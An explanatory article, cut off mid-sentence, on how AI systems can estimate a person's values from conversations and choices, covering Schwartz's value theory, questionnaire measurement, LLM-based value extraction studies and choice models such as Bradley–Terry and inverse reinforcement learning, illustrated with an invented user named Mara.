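# Learning a person's values from conversations and behaviour, and modelling how they change

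## What is being estimated, and from what

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person cares about from what they say and do, so that a computer system can act on it. Recommender systems have done a narrow version of this for years, predicting which item a user will click on next. Conversational assistants with a memory do a broader version, storing fragments of months of conversation and using them to give advice, draft messages and, increasingly, act on the user's behalf. Psychology offers one way to describe what these systems are estimating, along with questionnaires to measure it, while economics and machine learning represent a person's wants as a mathematical function.

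Mara, an invented user, is 24. For months she has talked to an assistant about two job offers. One pays far better but is in a city six hours away by train, and the other would keep her twenty minutes from her parents and younger brother. Some nights she wants to leave, and on others she writes that her mother sounded tired on the phone. The assistant keeps a value profile of her, which is a stored estimate of how much each goal on a list of broad goals matters to her. A few years later Mara has a child, and the assistant still bases its advice on the profile it built when she was 24.

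### Values, preferences, beliefs, moods and habits

A value is a broad goal that a person treats as important across situations. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, add that these goals differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. A preference ranks particular options, such as a nearby job over a distant one. In *AI and My Values*, a study of what a chatbot can learn about people from casual chat, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) describe a value as what someone considers important, a belief as what they take to be true, and a preference as what they choose over something else. Chat logs also contain moods, which are passing feelings, and habits, which are things a person does mainly because they usually do them.

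Suppose Mara writes that she needs to know she will be all right in five years, which suggests that she values security. That value favours the far job if she thinks savings keep people safe, and the near one if she thinks family does. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, tested how such beliefs affect the link between values and choices in an online experiment with 1,724 people. Participants read short descriptions that presented a choice neutrally, as furthering a given value, or as working against it. They then reported their attitude to the choice and whether they would make it. Their beliefs about the choice determined whether the value led them to favour or oppose it, and how strongly. In the paper's example, someone who cares about nature and believes that electric cars harm it will dislike them for that reason. A system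 that saw only the dislike would wrongly infer that this person doesn't care about nature. Similarly, an assistant might infer from Mara's leaning towards the worse-paid job that security matters little to her. That inference assumes that safety comes from savings, which Mara may not believe.

An assistant can also mistake a passing mood for a value. In a sample of chatbot reasoning that Yun and colleagues print, the model lists a user's complaint of being bored at work on an election day among the "values" it has extracted, and concludes that the user did not vote. If Mara writes after a row with her father that she wants to get as far away as she can, and the assistant records this as valuing independence, the row may still affect its advice when she is thirty. Habits can mislead just as badly. Mara has opened the same job site over breakfast since university, and an assistant could infer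 from the log a steady interest in leaving when the visits may only be part of her morning routine.

These confusions matter because the right response differs. If Mara is wrong about rents in the far city, she needs the figures, and if her mood is low, she needs time, but neither is a reason to rewrite the profile.

### The circle of values

The standard list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) traces it to the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive and do well. The original theory has ten values arranged in a circle, so universalism, in the last row here, is next to self-direction, in the first.

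| Value | Goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
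| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

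Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible because a single action can often serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict because pursuing one tends to get in the way of the other. For example, taking the far job would serve both achievement and stimulation, while taking the near one would serve benevolence and tradition.

The circle means that evidence about one value is also weaker evidence about the others. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) gives the example of new social practices such as using the internet. People who prize stimulation, or its neighbours hedonism and self-direction, take them up readily, while those who put tradition, conformity and security first tend to hold back. This is a pattern across many people, and one person can still care a great deal about two opposed values. Mara, who wants to get on in her career and also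 wants to look after her mother, may be such a person. In some data, the values are also less distinct than the circle suggests. GESIS, a German social science institute, fitted a model to answers that Germans gave in 2012 to a short survey version of the scale, and found a correlation of .98 between achievement and power, which makes the two barely distinguishable in those data.

Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many parts as they find useful. Schwartz and colleagues divided it into nineteen values and found support for this finer division in 15 samples from ten countries. They cite work in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not. A profile with a single entry for security would merge these two concerns,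 recording Mara's worry about the next five years under the same entry as a worry about national borders.

### Measuring values with portraits

The usual self-report measure is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ. Respondents read short portraits of people and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. For example, "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" is a portrait of someone who values conformity. The portraits do not present values as the topic, and respondents can answer without an abstract account of their own principles.

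The 57-item revision, the PVQ-RR, has three one-sentence items for each of the nineteen values. According to Schwartz's 2021 overview, its reliability averages .72 but ranges from .48 to .84 for individual values, where 1 would mean that a value's items agree perfectly. Researchers who check a chatbot's guesses against the PVQ-RR are therefore comparing them with scores that contain errors, which are larger for some values than for others.

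Answers also depend on whether respondents have their past, present or future selves in mind. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews that tested a new short version of the scale for the European Social Survey, a cross-national study of attitudes. Ukrainian refugees asked whether to describe themselves as they had been before the war or as they were now. The team added the word "now" to the introduction. Ordinary conversation has no such instruction, and Mara may speak in one evening as the student she was and as the manager she hopes to be.

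Before comparing people, researchers usually centre the scores. Some respondents call almost everything important and others are sparing with high marks, so the researcher subtracts each person's own average:

$$c_k = v_k - m$$

Here $v_k$ is the person's mean rating on the items for value $k$, and $m$ is their mean rating over all items. Suppose Mara rates security at 5.0 and averages 4.6 over all items, so her centred score for security is +0.4. Another user rates security at 4.2 and averages 3.2, so their centred score is +1.0. Mara's raw score is higher, but security matters more to the other user relative to their other values. Schwartz argues for measuring this relative importance because people trade values off against one another when they make decisions.

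Not everyone accepts routine centring. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that someone who rates most values highly may be more guided by values than other people are, rather than just inclined to give high ratings. They cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which the correlation between power and the personality trait of agreeableness was −.57 with centred ratings and −.25 with raw ones. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, compared centred and raw scores on simulated data. Centring gave more accurate scores when a common tendency affected all the ratings, except where the values were consistently and positively correlated with one another. Rudnev concluded that no general advice is possible.

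Centring causes a further problem when a profile has to follow someone over time. Centred scores on the nineteen values add up to zero, so they cannot all rise. If parenthood raised five of Mara's values by one point each and left the other fourteen unchanged, her average would rise by 5/19, or about 0.26, and each of the fourteen centred scores would fall by that amount. Those fourteen values would have dropped relative to the rest, but if adventure were one of them, an assistant would be wrong to tell Mara that she now cares less about it. Storing her average alongside the centred scores avoids this mistake.

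### The reward function

Economists and computer scientists mostly represent what a person wants by a reward function (economists call it a utility function) rather than by such a list. The function assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to rational choice theory, according to which choices reveal preferences, and preferences that obey certain axioms can always be represented this way. Many methods for training AI systems on human behaviour, or on people's comparisons between answers, also assume that choices reveal preferences that can be represented by such a function.

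A simple reward function for Mara adds up what each job offers, weighted by how much she cares about it:

$$R(\text{job}) = w_A \, a(\text{job}) + w_F \, f(\text{job})$$

Here $a$ is the career advancement she expects from the job, $f$ is the time with her family that she expects, and the weights $w_A$ and $w_F$ represent her values. Suppose the weights are 2 and 3. She scores the far job 9 for advancement and 3 for family, for a total of 27, and the near job 4 and 7, for a total of 29, so she leans towards the near one. Then the distant employer offers to let her work one week in four from her parents' house. Her family score for the far job rises to 5, its total rises to 33, and her preference reverses. The offer changed her belief about how much family time the far job allows, while her weights stayed the same. Since people do not always pick the option with the highest total, models usually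 add a parameter for choice consistency, β. Choices are random when β is zero, and as β increases they get closer to always favouring the option with the highest total.

This picture leaves out a lot, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. Using a reward function means assuming that Mara can compare any two options, but she may have no view on how much salary makes up for a missed Sunday lunch. The common form scores each state of affairs separately, so it can't easily represent wants that concern a stretch of time, such as having been around while her brother grew up. This approach also takes preferences as the starting point, but people often construct their preferences from reasons and values while deciding.

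A value profile has other gaps. It records Mara's priorities but nothing about jobs, so it can't recommend an offer until someone adds her beliefs about both. It leaves out context by design, although Schwartz acknowledges that people's priorities at work or with their family may vary around their general ones. It also doesn't specify exactly how much of one goal she would give up for another. Values are only one of many influences on behaviour, and Ponizovskiy and colleagues note that their effects are not strong, so even a perfectly accurate profile could be a poor guide to a single decision.

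### The evidence and its biases

The most direct evidence is what Mara says outright about her values. She might say it only to look good, but Schwartz cites findings from Finland and Israel that people's tendency to present themselves in a good light was unrelated to how important they said values were, and studies that link value ratings to behaviour such as voting and the choice of a university subject. Opinions on particular issues are a weaker guide. Schwartz describes a test of a survey battery that sorts people into materialists and postmaterialists. Replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" changed the number of materialists substantially, and which wording produced more of them depended on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time. Similarly, Mara's complaints about rents are primarily evidence about rents, and only secondarily about her values.

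Casual talk is much more plentiful. Yun and colleagues studied 20 people, who averaged about 159 exchanges each with a chatbot over a month. The model's estimates from these chats were too high on self-direction and too low on tradition, and participants objected when it gave too much weight to things they had merely happened to mention. One reason to expect this fault is that people talk about what they haven't settled. Mara discusses the jobs because she can't decide between them, and she may never mention a friendship or a faith that she takes for granted.

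Choosing means giving something up, so choices are harder to fake than words. But people can only choose from the options they have. Mara may take the near job because the far offer lapsed. Even with both offers open, her decision also reflects her beliefs and the ordinary quirks of human judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include loss aversion, sensitivity to how options are framed, and settling for what is good enough among these quirks.

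Corrections are evidence about the estimate itself, as when Mara strikes a sentence from a draft or tells the assistant that this is not what she meant. But she can correct only what she sees, so a hidden profile gets no corrections. People also let small errors pass, so silence is poor evidence of agreement. Usage records, such as clicks and hours spent, accumulate without any effort from her. Many recommender models assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding. That assumption is weakest when habit and mood most influence what people choose. The records also depend on what the app showed her.

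More data will correct some of these faults but not others. A quantity is identifiable when unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Someone who sees only the totals on receipts, each for one soup and one bread, will never learn the price of the bread, however many receipts they collect. Mara's choices can combine her values and beliefs in the same way, and there are proofs that choices alone can do little to separate the two.

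### From evidence to action, and back to the person

An assistant that serves Mara for years makes a series of inferences, and an error in any of them affects the later ones. It first uses her messages and choices to estimate how much each value matters to her. It may adjust the estimate for her life stage, relying on what is typical of people in their twenties when she has said little. As new messages arrive, it has to decide whether Mara has changed or has had a bad week, and update the estimate accordingly. Some advice also needs a forecast, since a thirty-year mortgage should suit what she will value at 40, when she may have a child at school. The assistant then acts on its estimates, by recommending one job or by leaving the other out of a summary. If this leads her to move to the far city, she will make friends there and get used to the work, and she may come to care more about achievement.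 The assistant will treat her next messages as fresh evidence, and they will seem to confirm its estimate even though its own actions helped to change her.

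## Estimating values from conversations

To estimate someone's values from their conversations, a system has to turn months of messages about trains, dinners and job offers into a score for each value. It can use a language model to read the messages. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes every step of one such system, a web application that uses a person's existing chat histories to show them which values they express to each friend, relative or colleague.

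### From chat log to profile

Users upload chat histories from services such as WhatsApp or Slack, with one file for each person or group. The system splits each history into conversations, starting a new one whenever more than two hours pass between messages. In pilot tests, thresholds under an hour split exchanges on a single topic, while thresholds over four hours joined unrelated ones. The exact threshold mattered little. When the researchers split three of their own logs at eight other thresholds, from half an hour to twelve hours, the resulting profiles correlated with the two-hour versions at about .99 or higher.

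A language model, Gemma 3 27B, then reads each conversation and rates the user on each of Schwartz's ten values, from 1 (the user rejects the value or acts against it) to 5 (the user strongly demonstrates it). When a conversation has no evidence for or against a value, the model enters −1 and the system leaves that rating out. The model also estimates, from 0 to 100, how much the whole conversation reveals about the user's values (insightfulness) and how strong the evidence is for each rating (confidence).

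These scores determine how much each rating counts. For value $k$ in conversation $i$, the weight is

$$w_{ik} = \left(0.2 + 0.8 \cdot \frac{\text{ins}_i}{100}\right) \cdot \frac{\text{conf}_{ik}}{100}$$

and the profile's score for the value is the weighted average of the ratings $s_{ik}$:

$$\bar{s}_k = \frac{\sum_i w_{ik}\, s_{ik}}{\sum_i w_{ik}}$$

At equal confidence, a conversation with the highest insightfulness score has five times the weight of one with the lowest. Suppose Mara uploads her chat with her mother. In a long talk about the job offers, the model rates security at 5, with insightfulness 90 and confidence 80, which gives a weight of about 0.74. In a short exchange about train times, it rates security at 2, with insightfulness 10 and confidence 20, which gives a weight of about 0.06. The model returns "no data" for a third conversation, about a soup recipe, so that conversation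 is left out of the average. The weighted average is 4.8, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5.

Each score has a margin of error, which widens when the ratings vary and when a few conversations have most of the weight. Mara's two conversations count as only about 1.15 equally weighted ones. But the margin reflects only how much the ratings differ between conversations, so if the model misclassifies her family's teasing as hostility every time, the ratings will agree and the margin will be narrow even though they are wrong.

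The system builds a separate profile for each relationship. Koo and colleagues call the values a person expresses in a relationship demonstrated values, and they treat no profile as more authentic than another. One participant's messages showed more power and less benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. He attributed this to having to direct people. To build a single profile of Mara, a developer would have to combine her relationship profiles, and a plain average over all her conversations would give the most weight to the values she expresses to whoever she messages most.

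The researchers also tried giving recent conversations more weight. In tests on their own logs, this did not bring the profiles closer to what users expected, so they dropped it. A conversation from three years ago therefore counts as much as one from last week, which makes the profiles less suited to people whose values change. One participant's universalism rose over several years of chats with her friends, as her politics moved from right to left. The system can plot such a rise over time, but her profile averages the earlier and later years.

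### What the odds ratios show

Eighteen people, with a median age of 19.5, supplied 79 chat logs for the evaluation. The researchers first tested whether they could tell from the ratings alone which relationship a conversation came from. They set aside 30% of the conversations and averaged the ratings of the rest into a typical profile for each relationship. They then matched each conversation they had set aside to the relationship with the most similar profile. This was right 36.8% of the time, compared with an expected 23.0% for guessing (odds ratio 2.00).

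A 23.0% chance of being right corresponds to odds of about 0.30. Doubling those odds to 0.60 raises the chance to about 37%, not 46%, so the method still matched nearly two in three conversations to the wrong person or group. It did better than guessing overall and for 16 of the 18 participants, but a single conversation gives little evidence of which relationship it belongs to.

The result also doesn't show what distinguishes the relationships. One participant scored high on achievement in a group for speedrunners, who compete to finish video games quickly, and he explained that this was just what the group talked about. If the ratings partly reflect topics, differences in topic alone could be enough to sort conversations by relationship.

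The second test compared the system's findings with participants' own impressions. Before seeing any output, participants rated how much they agreed with up to ten statements that they showed more of a given value towards one contact than towards another, giving 174 answers in total. The odds of stronger agreement rose by a factor of 1.78 for each one-standard-deviation increase in the difference the system had found. Excluding neutral answers, participants and the system agreed on the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

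The statements described only the largest of the differences that the system had found to be statistically significant. The test therefore did not cover small differences, or differences that participants would have noticed but the system missed. Koo and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people are poor judges of small differences in how they come across, so a disagreement about one would not show whether the participant or the system was wrong.

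Both tests compare one relationship with another, and neither checks whether scores are too high or too low overall. A system that scored everyone a point too low on tradition could pass both tests and still wrongly tell Mara that tradition matters little to her. Participants filled in the PVQ, but Koo and colleagues report no numerical comparison with it. They do not consider demonstrated values to be estimates of the general priorities that the PVQ measures.

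Within participants, ratings of neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle correlated at .26 on average and ratings of opposite values at −.17, as his theory predicts. This supports the ratings less than it appears to, because the model may have reproduced a pattern it had learned from texts about the theory. The researchers had told it to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory and to rate all ten values in one pass.

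### Comparing the estimates with a questionnaire

Yun and colleagues compared values estimated from conversations with participants' own questionnaire answers. Their 20 participants chatted with Day, a companion running on Claude Sonnet 4, and completed the 57-item PVQ-RR. The researchers instructed Day to behave like a close friend and told it nothing about values, so that values would come up only as people talked about their lives. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then answered every PVQ-RR item as if it were the participant, using only the chats.

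Averaged over the nineteen values, the model's answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. The rank correlation between estimated and self-reported values was about .58, which the researchers call moderate.

The percentages mean little without a baseline. If the model and the participant each picked one of the six answers uniformly at random, they would match exactly in 6 of the 36 possible pairs (16.7%) and come within one point in 16 (44.4%). Real answers tend to bunch together, which raises both figures. If both picked at random from only 4, 5 and 6, they would match exactly 33.3% of the time and come within one point 77.8% of the time. Both figures are higher than the study's, even though random picks use no information about anybody. Answers on some values, such as wealth, were probably more spread out than this, so the study's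 true baseline is likely to be lower, but 63.6% is still less impressive than it first looks.

Yun and colleagues also report a statistic that allows for chance, the quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between paired answers}}{\text{average squared difference if answers were paired at random}}$$

A kappa of 0 means that the model's answers fit the right participant no better than they would fit another one picked at random, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two best and four of the worst values were these:

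| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | .48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | .41 |
| Power through wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | .11 |
| Security of society | 20.6% | 54.0% | .08 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 19.0% | 50.8% | .07 |
| Self-direction of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | .01 |

The bottom row shows that raw agreement can be misleading. On self-direction of thought, the model came within a point of participants three times out of four, yet its kappa is almost zero. This is probably because nearly everyone says it is important to form their own opinions, so a model that gives everyone a high score will usually be close even if it has learned nothing about how people differ. On humility, the model was within a point much less often but was far better at telling people apart.

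The average kappa over all nineteen values is low, at about .25. The correlation of .58 looks better, but it may benefit from the same effect. A model given only the fact that most people put close friends and family above power over others would get much of a typical ranking right. The kappas are therefore more relevant for an assistant meant to estimate Mara's values in particular.

In a blind comparison, 20 participants saw two charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from the model, and chose the one that represented them better. Fifteen chose the questionnaire's chart. Of the five who chose the model's, one realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another thought that Koreans like herself tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale, and that the model's stronger answers were closer to the truth.

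A further experiment tested whether the estimates were good enough for a model to answer on someone's behalf. Models answered questions about wealth, community and personal matters as the participant might, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer was like them. With ratings rescaled so that all 1s would be 0% and all 6s would be 100%, answers based on a month of chats scored 77%, and answers based only on the questionnaire's nineteen numbers scored 73%. Answers based on random values still scored 51%, and participants explained that these were often pleasant and general enough to suit anyone. The ratings reflected tone as well as content, so the chat-based answers may have scored slightly higher partly because the model copied how participants write.

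The participants' average age was 23, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge that few of them may have prioritised tradition or security. The model's errors could be quite different for older or more religious users.

### Silence, topics and audience

A participant rated himself 5 out of 6 on a questionnaire item about how important it is to him that his country is secure and stable. The model rated him 2 and explained, writing as him, that this was "not really something I think about", although the subject had never come up in the chats. He found the explanation convincing enough to doubt his own answer. The researchers' prompt required a score from 1 to 6 on every item, with no option to report that the chats contained no evidence.

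Direct mention of a topic isn't always necessary. For another participant, the model's estimate and the self-report were both 5 on the same item, although he had never discussed national security. The model drew on indirect evidence from his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school.

How much silence reveals depends on how likely the person would have been to speak. Suppose that, in a month of casual chat, 95% of people who care about national security would never mention it, and neither would 98% of those who don't care. If an assistant starts by thinking it equally likely that Mara cares or doesn't, her silence should lower its estimate that she cares from 50% to

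$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 49\%$$

Suppose Mara spends an hour weighing up two job offers and never mentions the pay. If 40% of people who care a lot about money would leave it out, compared with 80% of those who don't, the estimated probability that she cares a lot about money should fall from 50% to 33%. These percentages are invented, but the example shows why an assistant should treat an omission as evidence only when the conversation gave Mara a good reason to bring the subject up.

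The "no data" code in Value Faces is a sensible remedy only if the model uses it. In early tests, Gemma gave a 1, meaning active rejection, in 38% of the ratings where it didn't enter "no data". GPT-5.2, a stronger model, did so in 3.4%, and entered "no data" for about seven in ten of the cases that Gemma rated 1. The researchers then added to the prompt that a lack of evidence for a value doesn't show that the person lacks it. This cut the number of 1s from 767 to 359, though they still made up a fifth of Gemma's ratings.

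Errors like these add up. If the model reads five conversations about soup recipes in Mara's chat with her mother and scores security at 1 in each, with insightfulness 20 and confidence 50, her security score falls from 4.8 to 2.8, even though the conversations give no evidence that she values security less.

Some values also come up much less often than others. In the Value Faces logs, the model rated self-direction, stimulation and conformity in over 94% of conversations, but universalism in only 21% and tradition in 18%. In the chats with Day, culture made up 6.3% of topics, while people and lifestyle made up 45%. Estimates of tradition therefore rest on far less evidence than estimates of self-direction, and a system that fills the gaps with low scores will make its users look less traditional than they are. It might instead infer Mara's age from her writing and fill the gaps with scores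 typical of people in their twenties, which would be a more informed guess.

The log can also miss the most important conversations. One participant in Value Faces texted his peers but phoned his father about anything serious. Another used one app to arrange when to meet a friend and a different app to talk with him. If Mara messages her friends all day and rings her mother on Sundays, a system that has only her texts will learn a lot about her social life and almost nothing about her family.

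The values a person expresses also depend on whom they are talking to. An assistant that reads only its own chats with Mara sees just one of her many relationships, and talking to it may temporarily shift what she says matters to her. One of Day's users compared herself to the moon, with only one side visible to an observer. She didn't think the visible side was fake, and an assistant would be wrong to discard it. But the assistant can't tell from its own chats which parts of Mara's profile would also hold when she is with her parents.

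### Stated values and disagreement between readers

A system can avoid most guesses based on what people leave unsaid by recording only the values they state. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (*Values in the Wild*, 2025) did this for privacy reasons when they studied 308,210 conversations between users and Anthropic's assistant Claude, selected because they called for some subjective judgement. If a user wrote that they wanted a family reunion to strengthen family bonds, the method would record "family bonds". It would not infer a concern for relatives with little money from a remark that one venue was cheaper.

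The method found 2,483 distinct human values, but none in 54.9% of the conversations. The most common were authenticity (3.8% of conversations), efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%). These often sound like standards for a piece of work. Someone who asks for a clear and efficient email has said very little about what matters to them in life. A cautious system would therefore learn slowly, and much of what it learned would not belong in a value profile.

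Human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversation 98.8% of the time. But a reviewer can confirm that a user wanted a cover letter to sound authentic without knowing whether authenticity matters to that user elsewhere. Huang and colleagues counted values by conversation and did not profile individuals, so the 98.8% figure is not evidence that a system can describe a person's values that accurately.

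Reviewers who check an existing label also have an easier task than people who must choose one. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly posts from the social network X expressed each of the nineteen values. Although every rater first had training in what the values mean, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only .20. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it expressed concern for equality, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

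This figure is low partly because of the measure. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero, and a small change in one score can move a value past many others in the ranking. The researchers consider the figure conservative and useful mainly for comparisons. But raters also seemed to bring their own priorities to the task. For eight of the nineteen values, how strongly a rater held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

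Language models, like human raters, have their own tendencies when judging values. Without adaptation, GPT-4o's agreement with individual raters was .165, lower than the raters' agreement with one another. After the researchers trained it on posts where raters had largely agreed, its agreement rose to .294, about as high as for the average judgement of eight or more people.

The researchers then calibrated the trained GPT-4o's ratings to each user. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts, and the researchers picked the 25 combinations of a post and a value that best captured how people's readings differ. Each rater in the main study answered a question about each combination. A statistical model combined these answers with GPT-4o's ratings to predict which values that person would see in a new post. Agreement rose to .334, 66% higher than agreement between two people.

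These findings concern what readers see in other people's posts, and they don't show that anyone can recover what the writers valued. But the same approach might help with a profile. One participant in Value Faces showed affection to a close friend through bluntness and teasing, as the friend did to him, and he associated rising benevolence in their chat with growing formality. A model that treats politeness as a sign of care would misjudge that friendship. If Mara rated a few dozen of her own past conversations, a system could learn how her family's way of talking relates to what they mean. Epstein and colleagues did not test this use, and it would still rely on Mara's account of herself.

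### Whether self-report should be the standard

Most of these tests treat people's own reports as the truth and count every departure from them as an error. One good reason for this is that people have been present in every situation where their values might matter, including those that never reached a chat log. The questionnaire also asks about every value, so researchers don't have to infer values from what people left unsaid. Outsiders also often lack the context to judge. One chat in the Value Faces study contained threatening and religious language that anyone else reading the transcript would have misunderstood, because it came from joke photographs and a reference to the film *The Exorcist*.

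However, people misjudge themselves and misread questionnaires. Some of Yun and colleagues' participants misunderstood items, and one hesitated over "secure and stable" because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. Another said his survey answers were partly meant to make him feel better about himself, and that a wish to be rich, which he hadn't admitted, had shown in his chats. The group's answers to the three items for self-direction of thought were barely consistent, with a reliability of .18. Those scores were mostly noise, so no method could have matched them closely.

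Yun and colleagues point out that the model's answers were about as consistent as the participants' own, with a median reliability of .78 against .72. But consistent answers can still be inaccurate, as the model's answers on face were, with a reliability of .78 and a kappa of .07. One participant had told Day that she existed as if embarrassed to exist, and the model gave her 6 out of 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed. She gave herself 3, saying that she didn't much care what others thought of her. A model that confuses shyness with concern for reputation can make the same mistake on all three face items, which would make its answers consistent but wrong.

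In other cases, the questionnaire and the chats may both be right. One participant rated herself 5 on caring for nature, but the model gave her 2. She thought the lower score was fair because she cared a lot about nature but did little for it. The questionnaire recorded what she considered important, while the chats recorded how she lived. Koo and colleagues similarly warn against treating what people express as a noisy version of some underlying trait.

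Self-report is still the better standard for a profile of broad goals, because the objections to it mostly concern particular items and people, while the gaps in chat estimates affect whole values. It is a weaker standard for predicting what someone will do. Neither Koo and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues tested whether the chats or the questionnaire better predicted participants' later decisions, which would be a fairer test than checking how well one reproduces the other. If Mara's questionnaire puts security near the top and her chats put it near the bottom, that is a good reason for an assistant to ask her about it, but not to replace her answer with its own.

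## Estimating values from choices

Mara's choices show more reliably than her conversations how much of one goal she would give up for another. To infer her values from these choices, a system needs a model of how people's values lead to their choices.

### The exponential choice model

In the simplest model, people always take the option they value most. If Mara made a single mistake, this model would rule out her true values, so researchers prefer a model in which people are more likely to take options they value more. The usual model gives each option a positive weight and assumes that the chance of picking an option is proportional to its weight. It also assumes that the odds of picking one option over another depend only on the difference in their values.

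Suppose Mara values the far job $d_1$ more than the near one, and the near one $d_2$ more than a third. Her odds of picking the far job over the third are then her odds of far over near multiplied by her odds of near over third. If $f$ is the function that turns differences in value into odds, it has to satisfy

$$f(d_1 + d_2) = f(d_1)\, f(d_2)$$

The only continuous functions that do this are exponentials, $f(d) = e^{\beta d}$. The probability of picking option $c$ is therefore

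$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where $r(c)$ is the option's value, β is choice consistency, and the sum runs over all the available options. In the first version of Mara's job decision, the near job scored 29 and the far one 27. With β at 0.5 she picks the near job 73% of the time, and with β at 2 she picks it 98% of the time.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the same formula for someone who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower β. The paper also shows that many kinds of behaviour fit the formula once a system works out what the person could have done instead. If Mara deletes a sentence from a draft, for example, she has chosen the draft without it over the draft with it. The system may get the alternatives wrong, as it would if it didn't know that the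 far offer had lapsed.

### Mara's hundred Saturdays

When there are only two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers of language models use to learn from people's comparisons between pairs of answers.

Suppose that on 100 Saturdays Mara could either see her family or work a shift, with about the same hours and pay each time. She chose her family on 80 of them. If $w_F$ is the value to her of a Saturday with her family and $w_P$ is the value of a shift's pay, then

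$$\beta\,(w_F - w_P) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.386$$

With 100 choices, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.49. More Saturdays would narrow it, but we could still estimate only the product of β and the difference in weights. If β is 2, the difference is 0.69, and if β is 0.5, it is 2.77. Mara could be choosing carefully and mildly prefer family time, or choosing carelessly and strongly prefer it. The distinction will matter if her share later drops to, say, 65 in 100.

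People's preferences don't always fit the model in practice, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes. Mara might prefer the far job to the near one for its pay, the near one to a third job for its hours, and that third job to the far one for its location. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that fitting the model to such preferences gives the scores whose predictions come closest to the real probabilities, with more weight on the pairs that people compare more often. If Mara preferred each job to the next in the cycle 80% of the time, and compared all three pairs equally often, the three jobs would get identical scores and her profile would wrongly show her as indifferent between them.

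### Setting the consistency parameter

Researchers often set β to 1 or another default. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this matters by simulating people who gave feedback on routes across a small grid. The system first estimated β from feedback about known goals, then used that estimate to infer unknown ones. When the feedback was very noisy, this worked much better than assuming a β of 1, and about as well as using the true β.

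They also found that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low, because the system becomes overconfident. Suppose an assistant thinks Mara is equally likely to value a family Saturday one unit more or one unit less than a shift, and then sees her take one shift. The probability that she values the shift more rises from 50% to 62% if β is 0.5, but to 95% if β is 3, even though she may have been too tired to say no to her manager.

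Estimating β is harder for Mara than in the simulation, because nobody can assign her a known set of values and observe the choices she makes with them. An assistant could ask her to choose jobs for an imaginary friend whose priorities it specifies, but she might choose more or less carefully when the job is her own.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Many choices make sense only as part of a plan. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a sequence of actions and where each action leads. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the original form, which assumes that the person acts optimally. The Bayesian form allows for mistakes and represents uncertainty about the reward function.

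| | Original form | Bayesian form |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A model of how actions change the person's situation, and what the person does in each situation | The same kind of model, some observed actions, a value for β, and a starting probability for each reward function |
| Procedure | Keep every reward function under which the person could not have done better | Raise the probability of reward functions that make the observed actions likely, and lower the rest |
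| Output | A set of reward functions | A probability for each reward function |

In the original form, the test for each reward function $R$ is a theorem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell from 2000. A person's behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

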